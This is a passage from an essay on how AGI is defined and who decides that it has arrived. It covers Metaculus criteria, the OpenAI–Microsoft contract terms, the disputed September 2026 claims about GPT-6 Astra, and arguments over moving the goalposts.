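| Stronger | Average 90% on the MMLU exam, with at least 75% in every subject | Average met, every subject uncertain |
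| Stronger | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt | Plausible, but developers seldom report it |

Several of the gaps are weak evidence about what machines can do. The training data of a model built from much of the internet almost certainly includes more than ten SAT papers. A company could train one without them, but has little reason to. The MMLU condition is flawed because the exam itself contains errors. Aryo Gema and colleagues checked samples of it in 2024 and found errors in 57% of the virology questions, so a system that knew virology perfectly might still score below 75% in that subject. The model car is a better reason not to declare parity, since it requires an ability that language models have not shown.

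These details may also affect the forecasts. In October 2025, the estimate on *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) was October 2027. By July 2026 it had moved to August 2028, although models had improved considerably. Perhaps forecasters are partly predicting when somebody will run the remaining tests and satisfy Metaculus that the results count.

People can agree on criteria and still reject the result. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a prediction market on whether a system could meet all the stronger criteria and still not deserve the name AGI, for instance because it cannot develop new abilities on its own. Traders put the chance at 76%, but there were only seven of them, so the figure is hardly evidence of general opinion. The market's author will decide the outcome by whether they feel comfortable calling the system AGI.

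### When a definition was worth money

OpenAI and Microsoft had a stronger reason than any forecaster to agree on who would decide when AGI had arrived. Their original terms excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology and left that decision to OpenAI's board. An early declaration would therefore have benefited OpenAI and hurt Microsoft.

OpenAI and Microsoft tried replacing the board's judgement with a profit threshold. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* recounts reports that their 2023 contract tied AGI to systems capable of generating at least $100 billion in profit. Profit is easier to check than intelligence, but it also depends on prices and competitors. A machine that matched every human worker might earn little if several companies sold equally good ones, while a narrow product with no rivals could make $100 billion.

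On 28 October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced another procedure. OpenAI could still declare that it had reached AGI, but it would keep sharing its revenue with Microsoft until an independent panel of experts verified that it had. The announcement did not say who would sit on the panel or what test it would use.

No declaration is known to have reached the panel. On 27 April 2026 the companies changed their deal again, so that the payments run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later said there was no longer any "contractual AGI triggering". The change removed the conflict that had made the panel necessary. It also removed one of the few situations in which a false claim of AGI would have had to withstand a formal challenge from someone with money at stake.

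### The claims of September 2026

Brockman ended OpenAI's 3 September briefing on GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". When reporters asked about the term, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, he thought people would eventually date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials.

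Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips that such models run on, was less guarded and said that AGI had arrived. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that announcing AGI without defining it confuses the debate. He also argued that Astra did not meet the usual definitions, because good results on particular benchmarks do not show that a system can handle the full range of things people do. His first objection would hold even if Astra were AGI, because nobody can check the claim without a definition.

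OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, and the company had its own test of such work, GDPval. But Tech Trenches points out that OpenAI left GDPval results out of both the launch announcement and the system card, the technical document published with the model. A high score would not have proved AGI, because GDPval tests single tasks rather than whole jobs, but it would have been relevant evidence.

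A week after the launch, the AGI Society tried to supply the missing comparison by setting Astra's results beside the tests that researchers had proposed over the years. Some were recent benchmarks on which Astra had been tested directly, including ARC-AGI-3, where it scored up to 99.9%. Others were decades old, and for these the society often had no results for Astra itself. It could cite only earlier GPT models' results for Turing's game and for the Lovelace test, in which a machine must create something that its designers cannot explain from the way they built it.

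The society took seven of the older proposals from a survey published in 2020: Turing's game, the Lovelace test, psychometric testing, the coffee test, the robot student, Nilsson's employment test and the Piaget-MacGyver Room, in which a machine faces psychological tests and improvised problems. No system is known to have taken the coffee, student or employment tests in full. At least five of the seven had apparently not been run on Astra when Brockman and Huang spoke: those three, Turing's game and the Lovelace test.

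Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports the society's conclusion that the published evidence did not yet support a claim of AGI. It also warns against assuming that the model lacks an ability because nobody has tested it. The society distinguished Astra's work from that of another OpenAI model. OpenAI had announced a proposed solution to a famous mathematical problem about fluid flow, but a more capable internal model produced the proof and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it, so Astra should not be credited with both achievements.

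Forrester, a consultancy, reached a different verdict on the same model. Its report *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* classifies Astra as "competent AGI", the first of its four stages. Forrester had forecast that this stage would arrive between 2026 and 2030, and now says it is happening. It expects a system at this stage to carry out related tasks over several days, recognise gaps in its own knowledge and refine its actions by criticising its own work, but only within a specific domain and under close supervision. Many people would call such a system a capable specialist. Forrester made the forecast, defined the stage and judged whether it had been reached. Kapor and Kurzweil set up a committee to avoid that arrangement.

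The origin of the term "artificial general intelligence" does not settle who decides that parity has been reached. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) recounts that Shane Legg suggested the term in the early 2000s, while discussing a book title with Pei Wang and other researchers. A few years later the physicist Mark Gubrud told them he had used it in 1997, in an article on military technology. Legg and Wang have since defined intelligence in different ways, so even the people who popularised the term do not agree on how to recognise artificial general intelligence.

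### Moving the goalposts

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse critics of moving the goalposts by demanding a harder test each time a machine passes one. They have some good examples. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. After machines mastered Levesque's Winograd sentences, researchers decided that doing so did not show common sense. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to near-perfect in about six months, and its makers are already preparing a successor.

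The usual defence is that a machine's success revealed flaws in those tests. Deep Blue could beat the world chess champion but do nothing else, so Hofstadter had good reason to conclude that he had been wrong about chess. Changing a test after learning that it measures the wrong thing is ordinary scientific practice. Psychologists would change a memory test if they found that people could pass it by guessing.

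Many critics also stated their objections long before any machine passed. By 1990, Block, Searle and French had explained why convincing conversation might not be enough. ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. These critics may have been wrong, but they did not change their standards in response to Astra.

The standard for machine intelligence can seem to rise even if no critic changes their mind. Of three hypothetical critics in 1990, one would call a machine intelligent if it became a chess champion, another if it could converse convincingly, and the third only if it could hold down any job. The first stops objecting after Deep Blue wins, and the second after GPT-4.5 passes for a person. Someone who listens only to the remaining objectors would think the critics had raised their demands twice.

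Marcus is a good test of the charge of moving the bar because he wrote his standard down. He and Miles Brundage chose their ten tasks at the end of 2024. A forum thread, *On Progress Toward AGI*, quotes him as saying after Astra's launch that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of them. One participant replied that he had "set the bar quite high". That is fair, since hardly any person could do eight of the ten, but it doesn't accuse him of changing his standard.

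The defence is weaker when a critic who rejects an old test cannot name an important ability that the test was supposed to guarantee and that the machine lacks. Critics of Astra can offer some evidence of this kind. Huxiu reports that Astra invented its own notation for keeping track of unfamiliar games but did not carry it over to later tasks. It also describes an AI-run shop in San Francisco that fell behind on the rent, granted leave too freely and lost $62,000 in four months. The shop is weaker evidence, because many new shops run by people lose money too.

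Whatever anyone thinks of AGI, tests also need to be replaced because companies prepare for any test they can see in advance. That is why Ng wanted judges to invent the tasks themselves. But a test that changes every year cannot establish that parity has been reached unless its designers say in advance which result would satisfy them enough to stop looking for a new test.

Developers have also changed their standards. OpenAI's charter based its test on economic work, while the company's contract with Microsoft reportedly used profit. At the launch, Brockman relied on his own impression: "For me personally, I do think we're there." Tech Trenches acknowledges that OpenAI never replaced the charter's definition, but the company did not show that Astra met it.

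### Acceptance without a test

In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh says that the "general" in AGI "probably means there will never be a single test." Evans and Messina had reached much the same conclusion about intelligent systems 26 years earlier. If they are right, people might still come to accept without one that machines have matched human intelligence, gradually, as the meaning of a word changes.

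Turing forecast that people would come to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. The claims of September 2026 did not meet that standard, because Marcus and others contradicted them within days. According to Diario TI, Brockman conceded that the moment of general agreement OpenAI had once imagined had not happened.

Huxiu goes further and argues that the disagreement proves AGI has not arrived, since people would not disagree if a machine had crossed the threshold. That does not follow, as the article itself traces the dispute to incompatible definitions, which emphasise economic value, efficient learning, a profile of mental abilities and the acceleration of research. Aguilera Briones found that the same evidence can lead to different conclusions under different definitions. Usage could also shift for reasons unrelated to ability, because people may stop objecting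 to the word if companies advertise their products as AGI for long enough.
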